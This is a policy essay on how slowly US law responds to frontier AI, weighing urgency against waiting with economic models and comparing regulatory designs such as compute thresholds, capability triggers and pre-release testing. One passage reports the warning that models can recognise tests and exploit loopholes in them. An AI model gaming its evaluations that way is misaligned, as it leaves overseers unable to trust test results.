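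Just Security instead explains the June order as an example of how this administration governs generally, by controlling access to something that others need. The White House used the same approach with universities, offering privileged access to federal money in return for new obligations. The university case suggests that this way of governing doesn't require a fast-moving technology. Rapid advances may still make it easier to excuse, because an official can more readily defend a secret letter about a model that might be dangerous this week than one about a college.

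### What the speed cost

The fast federal actions differ a good deal in what they gave up:

| Action | Time to take effect | Legal basis | Published text | Who had to comply | Lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty in the 2023 order | 90-day deadline | Defense Production Act | Yes | Every developer above the threshold | Until revocation on day 448 |
| Export-control letter | Same day | Export law, read in a new way | No, though Reuters saw a copy | Anthropic | 18 days |
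| GPT-5.6 request | Same day | None cited | No | OpenAI, by agreement | About 12 days |
| Voluntary framework | 60 days | None cited in the order | No | Developers that take part | Still in place |
| September accord | Same day | None | Yes | Six companies, by promise | Still in place |

The 2023 reporting requirement was the slowest of these to start but otherwise had the best mix of qualities. It applied to everyone above a published threshold and rested on a statute, though critics thought the statute was a poor fit. It required only information, so a mistake would have done the companies little harm. But it depended on one president staying in office, and developers had good reason to expect a change.

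The export-control letter was weakest on equal treatment. Anthropic was already fighting the Defense Department over how the military could use its models, and the department had tried to label the company a supply chain risk. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that the letter was part of that dispute. A more innocent explanation for part of the difference in treatment is that Anthropic had already released its models and OpenAI had not, so only OpenAI could be asked to wait. The government could settle the question by showing that it had tested both companies' models against the same standard. The House members requested the test results in June, but the results have not become public.

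Uncertainty also makes it hard for developers to plan releases. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" that shapes the industry without spelling out the rules. A developer cannot tell whether to allow for no delay, 12 days or 18. The policy also largely misses open-weight models, because export rules generally exempt published software. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that Supreme Court rulings have left only a narrow path to regulating such models.

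Still, a government that could not act within a day would be badly placed if a newly released model turned out to be helping attackers. Anthropic itself said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". Conner wants Congress to grant a temporary power of this kind, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Such a power could be modelled on the temporary restraining order, which a federal judge can issue without hearing the other side, but which normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. Under that limit, the Commerce Department would have had to justify its letter to a judge by 26 June.

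## Arguments over how much the delay matters

People who agree that a federal AI law would take four years may still disagree about whether the delay matters, because that depends on what harm AI does in the meantime and how good an earlier law would have been.

### The case for urgency

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for urgency in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the June 2026 essay that also called for mandatory testing. He compared lawmakers to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who needs a full day to greet another tree. In four years, AI models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the leading companies. Amodei thought one or two more years of the same trend would probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and Congress can spend longer than that on one law. Policymakers had begun to respond,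 but he worried that their first steps were at least a year behind the technology. The essay gives no basis for that estimate, but if time horizons double every four months, a year's lag is three doublings.

Being a year late matters more when the damage cannot be repaired afterwards, as in Amodei's worst cases. AI might help someone build a biological weapon that threatens millions. It might let a government or a company seize power by surprise, for instance with automated drones that obey unlawful orders human soldiers would refuse. A legislature that had lost power this way could not pass a law against it later. AI might also make autocratic repression permanent.

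The evidence for these dangers is uneven. AISI's network tests have demonstrated the cyber risk, but Amodei says only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that risks from autonomous AI may not be far behind. The warning about a seizure of power rests on an argument about what the technology would allow, and no case exists yet. Amodei also runs Anthropic, which could afford mandatory testing more easily than a small rival could. That is a reason to read the company's proposals closely, but it doesn't affect whether a pandemic can be reversed.

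Amodei thinks AI laws can come too early. In 2023 and 2024, he thought a law written in advance would probably create pointless duties and miss the most serious risks. Anthropic had the same trouble with its own safety policy. If it fixed a list of requirements for future models, items that hardly mattered could take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks were missing from the list. The company could rewrite its policy, but a statute is much harder to change. So Anthropic first supported transparency laws such as SB 53, and asked for binding rules only after Mythos Preview had made the cyber risk clear.

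### The case for waiting

The law scholars Dickinson and Frazier argue in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (2025) that policymakers are far more likely to err by acting rashly than by waiting too long. Their main reason is that statutes are "sticky". Even a bad law tends to survive once it is in force, because companies reorganise around it and the people who manage compliance gain an interest in keeping it.

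Their best example is a rule on the flammability of furniture that California introduced in 1975. Manufacturers met it by adding flame retardants, and because they did not want to make separate sofas for California, the rule became a national standard in practice. People understood the chemicals' harm to health only later. California kept the rule until 2013, when it adopted a test that furniture could pass without flame retardants.

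Dickinson and Frazier's AI example has held up less well so far. They warned in September 2025 that many more models than legislators intended had passed the compute thresholds in state bills, or soon would. By May 2026, Epoch AI could identify only three models above 10²⁶ operations, though the true number is probably higher. Dickinson and Frazier also argue that the thresholds are a poor measure of danger, which may still be true, and they object to duties that no agency has the expertise to enforce. Environmental impact statements, which federal agencies must prepare for major projects, can cost between $250,000 and $2 million each, and the Government Accountability Office found little information on whether they are worth the cost.

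An early rule can also deprive people of benefits they never find out about. Rinehart takes this argument much further than necessary, saying that if advanced AI reduces mortality, society should accept even large existential risks to get it. Rinehart's example, Apple leaving its AI features out of a 2024 iPhone update in Europe, is weak because Apple blamed a competition law, not the AI Act, and European users got the features the following spring. Drug approval is a better example. Amodei says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline, and he fears that a flood of AI-designed drugs will overload it. He therefore wants regulators to act faster on AI itself and to hold up what it produces for less time.

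Waiting is easier to defend when its advocates say in advance what they are waiting for. Dean Ball, who worked on the White House's AI Action Plan in 2025, recounts in *How I Approach AI Policy* that he opposed SB 1047 because he was not confident enough about the timing or nature of the threat. But he publicly promised to reconsider if models learned to reflect on their reasoning and correct their mistakes. OpenAI's o1 could do this, and Ball later supported SB 53.

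The dates in Ball's case also show how long the delay was. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, seventeen days before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 took effect almost sixteen months after that preview. Ball took only a few weeks to change his mind, and the rest of the time was spent making the law.

Some people who favoured waiting have since moved towards limited rules. Frazier (2026), in *The AI Future*, calls for "disciplined, rights-respecting, iterative governance". In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute sees the president's veto as a chance to pass light-touch rules that address the core concerns.

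### The economics of irreversible choices

For half a century, economists have studied when to act under uncertainty. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) considers choices such as whether to develop wild land. Development is permanent, but preserved land can still be developed later, when people may know more about its value.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest version, with two periods. Let A be the future value of the valley if it is developed and B its future value if it is preserved, both uncertain today. Keeping the choice open is worth:

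option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

E stands for the expected value. The first term is the expected payoff to a planner who learns the facts before choosing, and the second is the payoff to one who must choose today based on averages. The difference is never negative. Suppose preservation (B) is worth 0 and development (A) is worth either +6 or −4 with equal chances, so development is worth 1 on average. A planner who waits develops only if A turns out to be +6, which is worth 3 on average, so the option to wait is worth 3 − 1 = 2. Developing the valley now makes sense only if it earns at least 2 more in the first period than preserving it would.

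Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). Suppose a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $200 now and from next year will sell for either $300 or $100, with equal chances. At 10% interest, building today has an expected profit of $600, so by the usual test the firm should build. But waiting a year and building only if the price rises has an expected profit of about $773 in today's money. The firm gives up a year of sales but avoids owning a factory worth less than it cost if the price falls.

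Rinehart presents Dixit and Pindyck's theory as a correction to Arrow and Fisher's, one that shows caution has drawbacks. Fisher shows that the two theories are mathematically the same. Both support delaying an irreversible step, and they seem to conflict over AI only because people disagree about which step is irreversible. The theory supports early rules if that step is releasing a dangerous model, and waiting to regulate if it is passing a law.

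Usually a policy's costs and the damage it is meant to prevent are both hard to reverse to some degree. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, gave an example in which a government can adopt a pollution policy now, at an unrecoverable cost of $2 billion, or decide in ten years, when it will know how harmful the pollution is. An ordinary cost-benefit test favours acting now by $0.5 billion. Once Pindyck counts the value of waiting, acting now costs $1.330 billion and gains $1.243 billion, so waiting is slightly better. But a modest change in how long the pollution lasts reverses this result. If it disappears at 1% a year instead of 2%, the gain from acting now rises to $1.492 billion, and the government should not wait.

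Pindyck also found that greater uncertainty favours waiting, provided the average forecast stays the same. This holds even when the bad outcome has become worse, because a government that waits will still adopt the policy if the news is bad. Waiting saves it from paying for a policy it turns out not to need. That reasoning assumes the government can act as soon as the news arrives. Congress would still have to get through the whole legal lag, and the damage would continue throughout.

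A law can also be hard to reverse for political reasons. The economist Charles Sims writes that this "political inflexibility", like sunk costs, makes the best policy more lenient, and that the two together often outweigh the irreversibility of environmental damage.

### A model of transformative technology

The closest economic model to the AI case comes from Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. Each sector of an economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to be disastrous, and some sectors that have switched by then will be unable to switch back. A sector should switch when:

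αN − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)N/(ρ − g_N)]

N and O are the quality of the new and old technologies, which grow at rates g_N and g_O, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. The left side is the output gained today by switching. On the right, μ is the current belief that a disaster will ever come, λ is how quickly it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector gets stuck. The bracket is the resulting loss, where δ is the damage and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future.

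As long as nothing goes wrong, the estimated risk of disaster falls and more sectors should switch to the new technology. Adoption should therefore start slowly and speed up later. Private firms switch too early because they bear only part of any damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing use of the technology, or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

Their most surprising result is that faster progress can justify slower adoption. If a disaster would do more damage than the technology is worth, a higher growth rate g_N shrinks the last denominator and makes the possible loss much larger, while a short delay gives up little compared with the later gains. In their example, which starts with a 20% chance of disaster, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%. If the damage would be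 small, faster progress justifies faster adoption.

Acemoglu and Lensman's model only partly supports the case for urgency. It covers how a technology is used, not how it is developed, and its planner can impose or lift a restriction instantly. It also assumes that society learns about the danger at the same rate no matter how few sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach people how to use the technology safely, and that adoption could be faster if rules prevented misuse.

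### An illustration with legal lag

None of these models includes the time it takes to make or repeal a law. The simple one below does, but it is only an illustration with invented numbers.

Nobody yet knows whether a new capability is dangerous. Congress can start writing a rule now, or wait for the evidence and start only if the danger is real. The quantities are:

- p, the probability that the danger is real
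- h, the yearly harm at today's level, which grows at rate g
- c, the yearly cost of a needless rule
- w, the years until the evidence arrives
- t, the legal lag in years, counted from the day Congress starts
- r, the years needed to repeal the rule after the evidence arrives

If the danger is real, starting now brings the rule into force in year t instead of year w + t. The expected harm avoided is the harm done between those dates, multiplied by p:

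harm avoided = p × (h/g) × e^(gt) × (e^(gw) − 1)

If harm does not grow, this becomes phw. If the danger is not real, companies live with a needless rule from year t until its repeal in year w + r:

expected cost = (1 − p) × c × (w + r − t)

Take p = 0.1, h = 10, c = 1, w = 2, t = 2 and r = 3. With constant harm, starting now avoids 2 units of harm and costs 2.7, so Congress should wait. If harm doubles every year, starting now avoids about 17.3 units for the same cost. Harm doesn't have to grow anywhere near that fast to change the answer, since growth of about 10% a year is enough. Other changes have large effects too:

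| Change to the example | Harm avoided | Expected cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant harm | 2.0 | 2.7 | Wait |
| Constant harm, repeal takes 2 years | 2.0 | 1.8 | Start now |
| Constant harm, legal lag of 4 years | 2.0 | 0.9 | Start now |
| Harm doubles yearly | 17.3 | 2.7 | Start now |
| Harm doubles yearly, 1% chance of danger | 1.7 | 3.0 | Wait |
| Harm and the cost of the rule both double yearly | 17.3 | 36.4 | Wait |

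Slow repeal weakens the case for early rules, while slow enactment strengthens it. Each extra year of repeal adds 0.9 to the cost of starting now. Each extra year of legal lag subtracts 0.9, because a needless rule spends less time in force. If harm is doubling, the extra year of lag also doubles the harm avoided by starting now. The same committees and vetoes slow both enactment and repeal, so the repeal time, r, may often be close to the legal lag, t. If they are equal and harm is constant, the length of the lag doesn't affect the decision, and Congress should start now if the expected yearly harm, ph, exceeds the expected yearly cost, (1 − p)c.

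The time needed to repeal a rule varies widely. The EU amended its AI Act in under eight months, Colorado took two years to replace its AI law, and California's furniture rule lasted 38 years. In the example with doubling harm, waiting is better only if repeal takes more than 19 years.

The last row of the table is the biggest problem for the case for urgency. If AI's dangers double every year, its benefits might too, and a needless restriction would then block more benefits every year. The argument for starting now holds only if harm grows faster than the benefits a rule would block. That is plausible for a testing and reporting requirement, which blocks very little, but much less plausible for a ban. Also, a doubling of time horizons is not evidence that harm has doubled.

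Congress can also shorten the lag by preparing before it decides what to require. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay published by the Institute for Law & AI in April 2026, Winter and Bullock advise governments to avoid overregulation for now and build the staff, legal powers and sources of information they would need to regulate later. They argue that this preparation takes years, so it has to begin before the risks are unmistakable. In the example with doubling harm, the expected harm before the rule applies is 21.6 units if Congress waits for evidence and then takes two years, and 10.1 units if preparation cuts the two years to one.

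Winter and Bullock say their measures would burden companies only negligibly. That seems right for government hiring and whistleblower protections, but the measures also include mandatory government testing before release, which could delay a launch.

### Whether slow adoption gives governments time

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that society has more time than the capability figures suggest. After a better model is invented, companies have to turn it into products, and people and organisations have to change how they work to use them. Each stage, including invention, has its own speed limit, so they expect the transformation of the economy to take decades, as it did with electricity. They call this their median forecast and attach no probabilities to it.

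If they are right, a law on AI in hiring that takes four years could still arrive before most employers have changed how they hire. In the illustration above, slow adoption means a low g.

Misuse does not have to wait for organizations to adopt AI, because one person with a capable model can do harm on the day it comes out. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, takes up Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. By their account, Thompson accepts it for jobs but regards AI's risks as abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government action. They replied in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, where they concede that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption".

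Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to misuse is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks. They point out that automated tools have found software flaws faster than any human for years, and that anyone could download them. Defenders had the same tools and better access to their own systems, so software became safer. Narayanan and Kapoor want the same help for hospitals, schools and power grids, and tighter screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They argue that restricting models gains a few months at most before open-weight models catch up. AISI estimates four to seven months, which is only slightly longer.

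The comparison with older tools has weakened since May. Those tools find flaws, but a person still has to turn them into an attack. In AISI's hardest network test, GPT-6.2 Astra did both by itself, although it faced no human defenders.

Resilience also depends on the governments whose slowness is the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor say that it requires legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies, and that the federal government isn't known for being good at any of these. A bill to pay for hospital security goes through the same committees as a bill on frontier developers, and hospitals remain exposed while Congress considers it.

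By November 2026, the best-known sceptics of AI urgency had changed their position somewhat. Their original essay had said that keeping control of AI did not require drastic policy interventions. In July, Narayanan (2026) wrote in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework would hold unless there was a discontinuity, such as AI improving itself. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect people and organisations to limit the pace of social change. But they also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and say that adapting will take "dramatic institutional change" and that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time.

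### Whether law really lags technology

Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian law professor, objects to the whole image of a race between law and technology. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), Bennett Moses argues that a new technology does not create a legal problem merely by being new. Most existing rules go on working. A murder committed with a new kind of weapon is still murder, and nobody needs to pass a law to say so. Bennett Moses identifies four kinds of trouble that can arise, and AI has produced all of them:

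| Problem | Example from frontier AI |
|---|---|
| A new activity needs a law of its own | No federal statute requires developers to test models for dangerous capabilities |
| It is unclear how an old rule applies | Commerce treated remote access to a model as an export, against its own earlier advice |
| A rule covers too much or too little | SB 53's definition of an incident missed the attack on Hugging Face |
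| A rule rests on facts that are no longer true | Training thresholds assume that a model's power comes from its training |

These problems need different remedies. A court or an official notice can clear up uncertainty, but only a legislature can create a new duty. Fraud committed with a chatbot involves no legal lag because existing law already prohibited it. Bennett Moses's argument implies that "the law is four years behind" is meaningless until someone specifies which rule is missing. The pacing problem still exists, however, since two of the AI examples in the table concern laws passed or proposed specifically for frontier AI.

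### What existing law can do

People who favour waiting often argue that existing law already applies to AI. The Advocates' *Freedom First*, a libertarian statement, cites fraud, consumer-protection and civil-rights laws. Dickinson and Frazier put more weight on the common law, which judges develop case by case. If a chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to a real person, a court hearing a defamation claim can consider whether the company was at fault for publishing a falsehood. If a self-driving car hits someone, a court can consider whether its design was defective under product liability law. Standards such as "reasonable care" contain no compute threshold that could go out of date, and lawsuits bring out facts that no legislator could have predicted.

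Lawsuits under existing law can also start quickly. California sued OpenAI about four months after the Hugging Face attack, faster than any legislature has passed a frontier AI law, though Congress might move that quickly in a crisis. Courts take longer to reach a decision. Long notes in *AI v. the Law* that the Supreme Court has still not decided whether collecting other people's work from the web to train AI is fair use, although developers have been doing it for years. Dickinson and Frazier reply that slowness can be good if the alternative is locking in a mistake.

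A more serious weakness is that liability can't be the main defence against the worst risks, such as a pandemic, though it is a reasonable answer to defamation and car accidents. It works mainly by making companies pay after the event, so it deters them only up to what they can pay. A developer worth $50 billion has no more to lose from causing $5 trillion of damage than from causing $50 billion. A victim must also show that the developer caused the harm, which is difficult if a criminal used the model, and harder still if nobody can tell which model was used.

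Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, object to relying on old law at all. They borrow the idea of technical debt from software, where shortcuts taken to meet a deadline make every later change harder. They argue that governments build up "regulatory debt" when they use laws written for other purposes and industries instead of passing suitable ones. The June export-control letter is a clear example. They also count as debt the rules that Congress never wrote for data brokers, cloud computing and app stores, on which AI companies now depend. They want a new expert agency that would cover competition and data protection as well as safety testing.

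The idea fits some old laws much better than others. Export control was a poor tool for a domestic safety problem, but negligence and fraud laws are general by design, so a court that applies them to AI is using them as intended. The broad agency that Ramzanali and Lenhart propose would also take longer to create than a law on a few frontier developers, and they accept that narrower laws may be necessary today.

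Ramzanali and Lenhart make a stronger argument about accountability. When Congress leaves a gap, the president tends to fill it. The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, whom they cite, call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary agency rules. The secret framework for testing models is a fair example. So people who prefer Congress to wait cannot assume that AI will go unregulated in the meantime.

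### Deliberation and consent

The case for slow lawmaking is partly democratic. The *Federalist* essays of 1788 defended the Senate on the grounds that a single large assembly tends to yield to "sudden and violent passions", and a second chamber would make it stop and think. Amodei accepts part of this, writing that governments have grave powers and that it is usually best if they do not use them too hastily. Delay also gives the people a law will affect time to find out about it and object, and their consent means little without that chance.

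In a related argument about emergency powers, Narayanan and Kapoor say that ordinary procedures exist to keep restrictions on liberty accountable to voters, and that a government that bypasses them for AI will be tempted to do so for the next technology too. They recall that after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The delay improved the law, because the version Congress eventually passed applied only to people who knowingly helped with a crime.

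Colorado passed its 2024 AI law without much of this deliberation. The objections its legislators had not settled then led to two years of postponement and revision, so the state spent the time after the law was signed instead of before.

But a legislature that does nothing is also making a choice. A reader of Ball's essay asked in the comments whether waiting would "also lock us into a potentially costly path" during a critical window, and whether good policies could still pass once AI politics had become more bitter. Without a law, a handful of companies decide which models to release and how much testing is enough. Voters have not consented to those decisions either, and people harmed by a release have no more say in it than people bound by a hasty statute have in its passage.

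Hearings and public comments can make a law better and more legitimate, but that justifies only the time legislators spend deliberating. The AI bills that had cleared House committees by September 2026 gained nothing from waiting for floor time while members campaigned.

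## Rules designed to change with the technology

Congress can avoid passing a new law for every generation of models by writing a statute that an agency updates, or one whose duties start automatically when a model or company meets a set condition. Most of these designs save time at one stage of the regulatory process but lose some of it at another.

### Compute thresholds that an agency can update

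The best-known design is a compute threshold that regulators can adjust. The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold without new legislation, and SB 1047 would have let a state board change California's. Regulators liked compute because it helped them anticipate very large training runs. Caputo (2025) explains that governments could track the resources these runs needed. Scaling laws, which relate a model's training inputs to its performance, also gave them a rough forecast of how capable the resulting model would be.

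The number ages because developers learn to do more with less. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A developer can also make up for a smaller training run by letting the model compute for longer when it answers. Together, these effects give the training computation that a capability needs after t years:

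C(t) = C₀ / (s × k^t)

C₀ is the amount needed today, k is the yearly gain in efficiency, and s is the factor saved by the extra computation at answer time. The capability escapes a fixed threshold θ when C(t) falls below it, which takes this many years:

t = log(C₀ / (s × θ)) / log k

Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10²⁷ operations today, ten times SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶. The last column shows a hypothetical case in which longer answers replace two thirds of the training (s = 3).

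| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until a developer can stay under the threshold | The same, with longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 13 months |
| 10 times | 12 months | 6 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 4 months |

An agency that can lower the threshold without Congress can act faster, but it usually needs a rulemaking, which takes a median of 13 months according to the Cato Institute. In that time, the right threshold would fall by a factor of 3.3 at the slow end of the range and 84 at the fast end. The agency could set a lower threshold in anticipation, but the range is so wide that it would be guessing.

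The agency would also have to know what the compute threshold is for. A threshold meant to catch a fixed level of danger has to fall as training becomes more efficient, while one meant to catch only the most advanced models has to rise as developers train bigger ones. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) reads the EU's AI Act in the second way, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the best models available. A statute that only tells an agency to keep its threshold current could justify moving it in either direction.

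Counting the operations is also hard. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether the count should include failed training runs or the computation used to generate artificial training data. Their best example of a model that a compute threshold would miss is o1-mini, which OpenAI released in September 2024. It beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it.

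Moving the threshold to the answering stage would not solve this. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that efficiency gains would erode a limit on that computation too. Modifications that take little computation are also a problem for compute thresholds. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with a little more training, typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in pretraining, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

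Computation still matters. OpenAI's pretraining results improved faster in 2026 than in the years before, although Caputo had seen growing evidence in early 2025 that the era of progress through pretraining was ending. A rough threshold is also tolerable if crossing it triggers only a light duty. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes that developers confidentially register their most advanced models with the government before deploying them, disclosing each model's size, training data, tests and known risks. Commercial buyers would have to check the registration, so officials could stop sales by suspending it. Hadfield would set the threshold at the limit of the government's knowledge, without claiming that models become dangerous at that point. If the threshold is wrong, a company would fill in an unnecessary form or officials would miss a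 model for a while.

### Rules that attach to the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead of the model. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Companies change more slowly than models, and a legislator can follow a spending figure without understanding how developers train models. The trigger would therefore need fewer updates, and lawmakers would spend less time deciding on them.

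Some writers compare AI with banking. Regulators approve drugs one at a time because a drug changes little after approval, but a bank's products can become dangerous overnight if its internal controls fail. Some risks at a frontier AI developer also don't come from any single model. A spy might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that monitor the models. A hundred small models working together might be more dangerous than one large model, even though each is below the compute threshold.

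A rule with a spending trigger covers the developer that first produces a dangerous capability, but its weakness is that a rival could later reproduce the capability while spending too little to be regulated. If computation were the only cost, a $1 billion training programme would cost about $330 million a year later at the slow end of the range of efficiency gains, and $17 million at the fast end. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that legislators may have to change the spending threshold, and that rules for models and uses still have a place.

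SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act use both compute thresholds and financial tests, but the financial tests apply only to developers above the compute threshold. A rich company that stayed below the threshold would still not be covered. Covering developers that meet either condition would fix this, but it would also bring in more companies.

### Broad duties with details left to others

A statute can also state a general duty, such as managing catastrophic risk, and leave the methods to a standards body or a code of practice. Legislators then have less to argue about, and experts can revise the details without another vote. Europe's code for general-purpose models has worked this way, but the European standards for high-risk systems came too late.

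Hadfield sees two defects in the approach. Governments have left private bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable, even though that is a political choice. And the science that should fill in the details barely exists. A drug company knows how to run a clinical trial, but there is no agreed method for showing that a model is safe, so the duty stays vague however well it is drafted.

Letting each developer fill in the details is worse. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group ARI, says that all three leading developers have retreated from or worked around their own safety commitments in the past two years. It adds that no American law requires their safety practices to be adequate for the risks.

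A self-regulatory organisation could also write the details. In finance, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body, writes and enforces rules for securities brokers under the supervision of a federal agency. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Demis Hassabis both backed a version for AI in the summer of 2026. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) describes how such a body might work. Membership would be compulsory, a charge on computing providers would fund it, and it could offer engineers salaries of about $1 million, which no civil service would.

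Thomas recognises that an industry body would have little reason to keep its rules current, since its best strategy would be to write one acceptable set and stop. Under Thomas's proposal, the supervising agency could therefore demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and impose its own if the body's answer was inadequate. The agency, rather than the industry, would also control the membership threshold. Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board, as they do at FINRA, where the split is 12 to 10.

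Having an industry body draft the rules could cut implementation time a good deal, because the drafters would know the technology. But the agency's threat to write its own rule is credible only if it can write a competent one, and the industry body exists because agencies find that hard. Courts also require government approval of such private rules, so some official has to understand them.

### Duties triggered by a measured capability

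A law could refer to what a model can do instead of using computation as a stand-in for danger. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already do this in their own safety policies, which define capability thresholds above which a model needs stronger security and controls on release. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that such thresholds could be a key trigger for extra safety measures. In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" rules, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

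Rules triggered by a model's capabilities let legislators decide in advance. Suppose Congress had passed a law in 2025 requiring extra security for any model that could take over a simulated company network from start to finish. The requirement would have applied to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, when AISI reported the first complete takeover of its test network, and Congress would not have needed another hearing or vote. A new training method would not have made the law obsolete, because the law would depend on what a model can do.

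But Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if finding a dangerous capability brings on heavy duties, companies will investigate and disclose less, and the public depends on those investigations. Capabilities also emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. Even a willing tester may get the wrong answer because, as Bengio and colleagues warn, models can recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them.

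Some dangers have no agreed test. In November 2026 California's government published recommendations that include a power to cap recursive self-improvement (AI improving AI). Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether this would include using a coding agent to improve a training system, or having an agent run experiments and pick the best result. Most frontier developers already do something like this. Until officials can define what counts as recursive self-improvement, a rule triggered by it would cover either ordinary work or nothing.

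A sensible compromise is to use a company's size to decide whether its models must be tested, and the test results to decide what else the company must do. A large company could not avoid further requirements by leaving its models untested, though the outcome would still depend on the quality of the tests.

### Sunset clauses and scheduled reviews

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. A review clause requires someone to re-examine the law on a schedule. Both limit how long a bad rule stays in force, so legislators risk less by acting before the evidence is complete, though neither makes a rule take effect sooner.

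Sunset clauses have a mixed record in Congress. They did little to make the Patriot Act's surveillance powers temporary, but one ended the federal security programme for high-risk chemical plants, which the House had voted 409 to 1 to extend in July 2023. The programme lapsed after one senator, Rand Paul, objected to passing the extension by the Senate's fast procedure. A frontier AI law with an expiry date would face the same risk, and companies that disliked it would only have to prevent a vote to extend it.

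Drug regulation has a better example. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products, and the agency's power to collect those fees expires every five years. Congress renewed it every time through 2022, resetting the agency's performance targets each time. The companies want the reviewers that the fees pay for and the agency wants the money, so both lobby for renewal.

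Air pollution law relies on scheduled reviews rather than expiry dates. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to re-examine its national air-quality standards every five years, with advice from independent scientists. The annual limit for fine particles fell from 15 micrograms per cubic metre in 1997 to 12 in 2012 and 9 in 2024. The agency was able to update the standard in response to evidence without a new statute, but it repeatedly missed its deadlines, and campaigners had to sue to get reviews finished.

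A five-year review interval is reasonable for lung research, but at the current pace frontier AI's time horizons would double fifteen times in five years and six times in two. A review clause for AI would also need to allow reviews after events such as a serious incident or a model passing every existing test. Ball has proposed a more provisional system of private oversight bodies with periodic licence reviews. *Liability for Misuse of Models* describes it as openly transitional, to be replaced once the arrival of advanced AI is more settled.

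### Testing before release

A mandatory test before release would shorten recognition time, because officials would learn what a model can do before the public gets it. OpenAI proposed such a test in June 2026 in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, its blueprint for a federal law. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models. It could recommend safeguards but not block a release, and the developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its statutory deadline, for example because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

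Khan (2026) focuses on that deadline in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology that borrows the blueprint's title. The requirement is only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows, and it is weakest when CAISI is busiest. If CAISI had three teams that each needed the full 30 days allowed to evaluate one model, and five developers submitted models in the same week, two could release theirs without a finished evaluation. A developer that expected a bad report would therefore have a reason to submit its model when CAISI was busy.

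The blueprint proposes more money and faster hiring, and would start the requirement only when CAISI is ready. Khan notes that an early draft of the FRONTIER Act implied about $100 million a year, ten times the budget that Kornbluh reports. Even that might not be enough to compete with the salaries companies pay experts.

Khan suggests giving the agency a limited extension when it misses the date. This would also give frontier developers a reason to lobby for CAISI to be well funded and staffed, because an unfinished test would delay their releases. Drug companies agreed to pay for reviewers for the same reason, since a new drug cannot go on sale until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. Under OpenAI's version, by contrast, a developer in a hurry gains from a slow evaluator. With an extension, though, the agency could hold back a harmless model simply by being slow.

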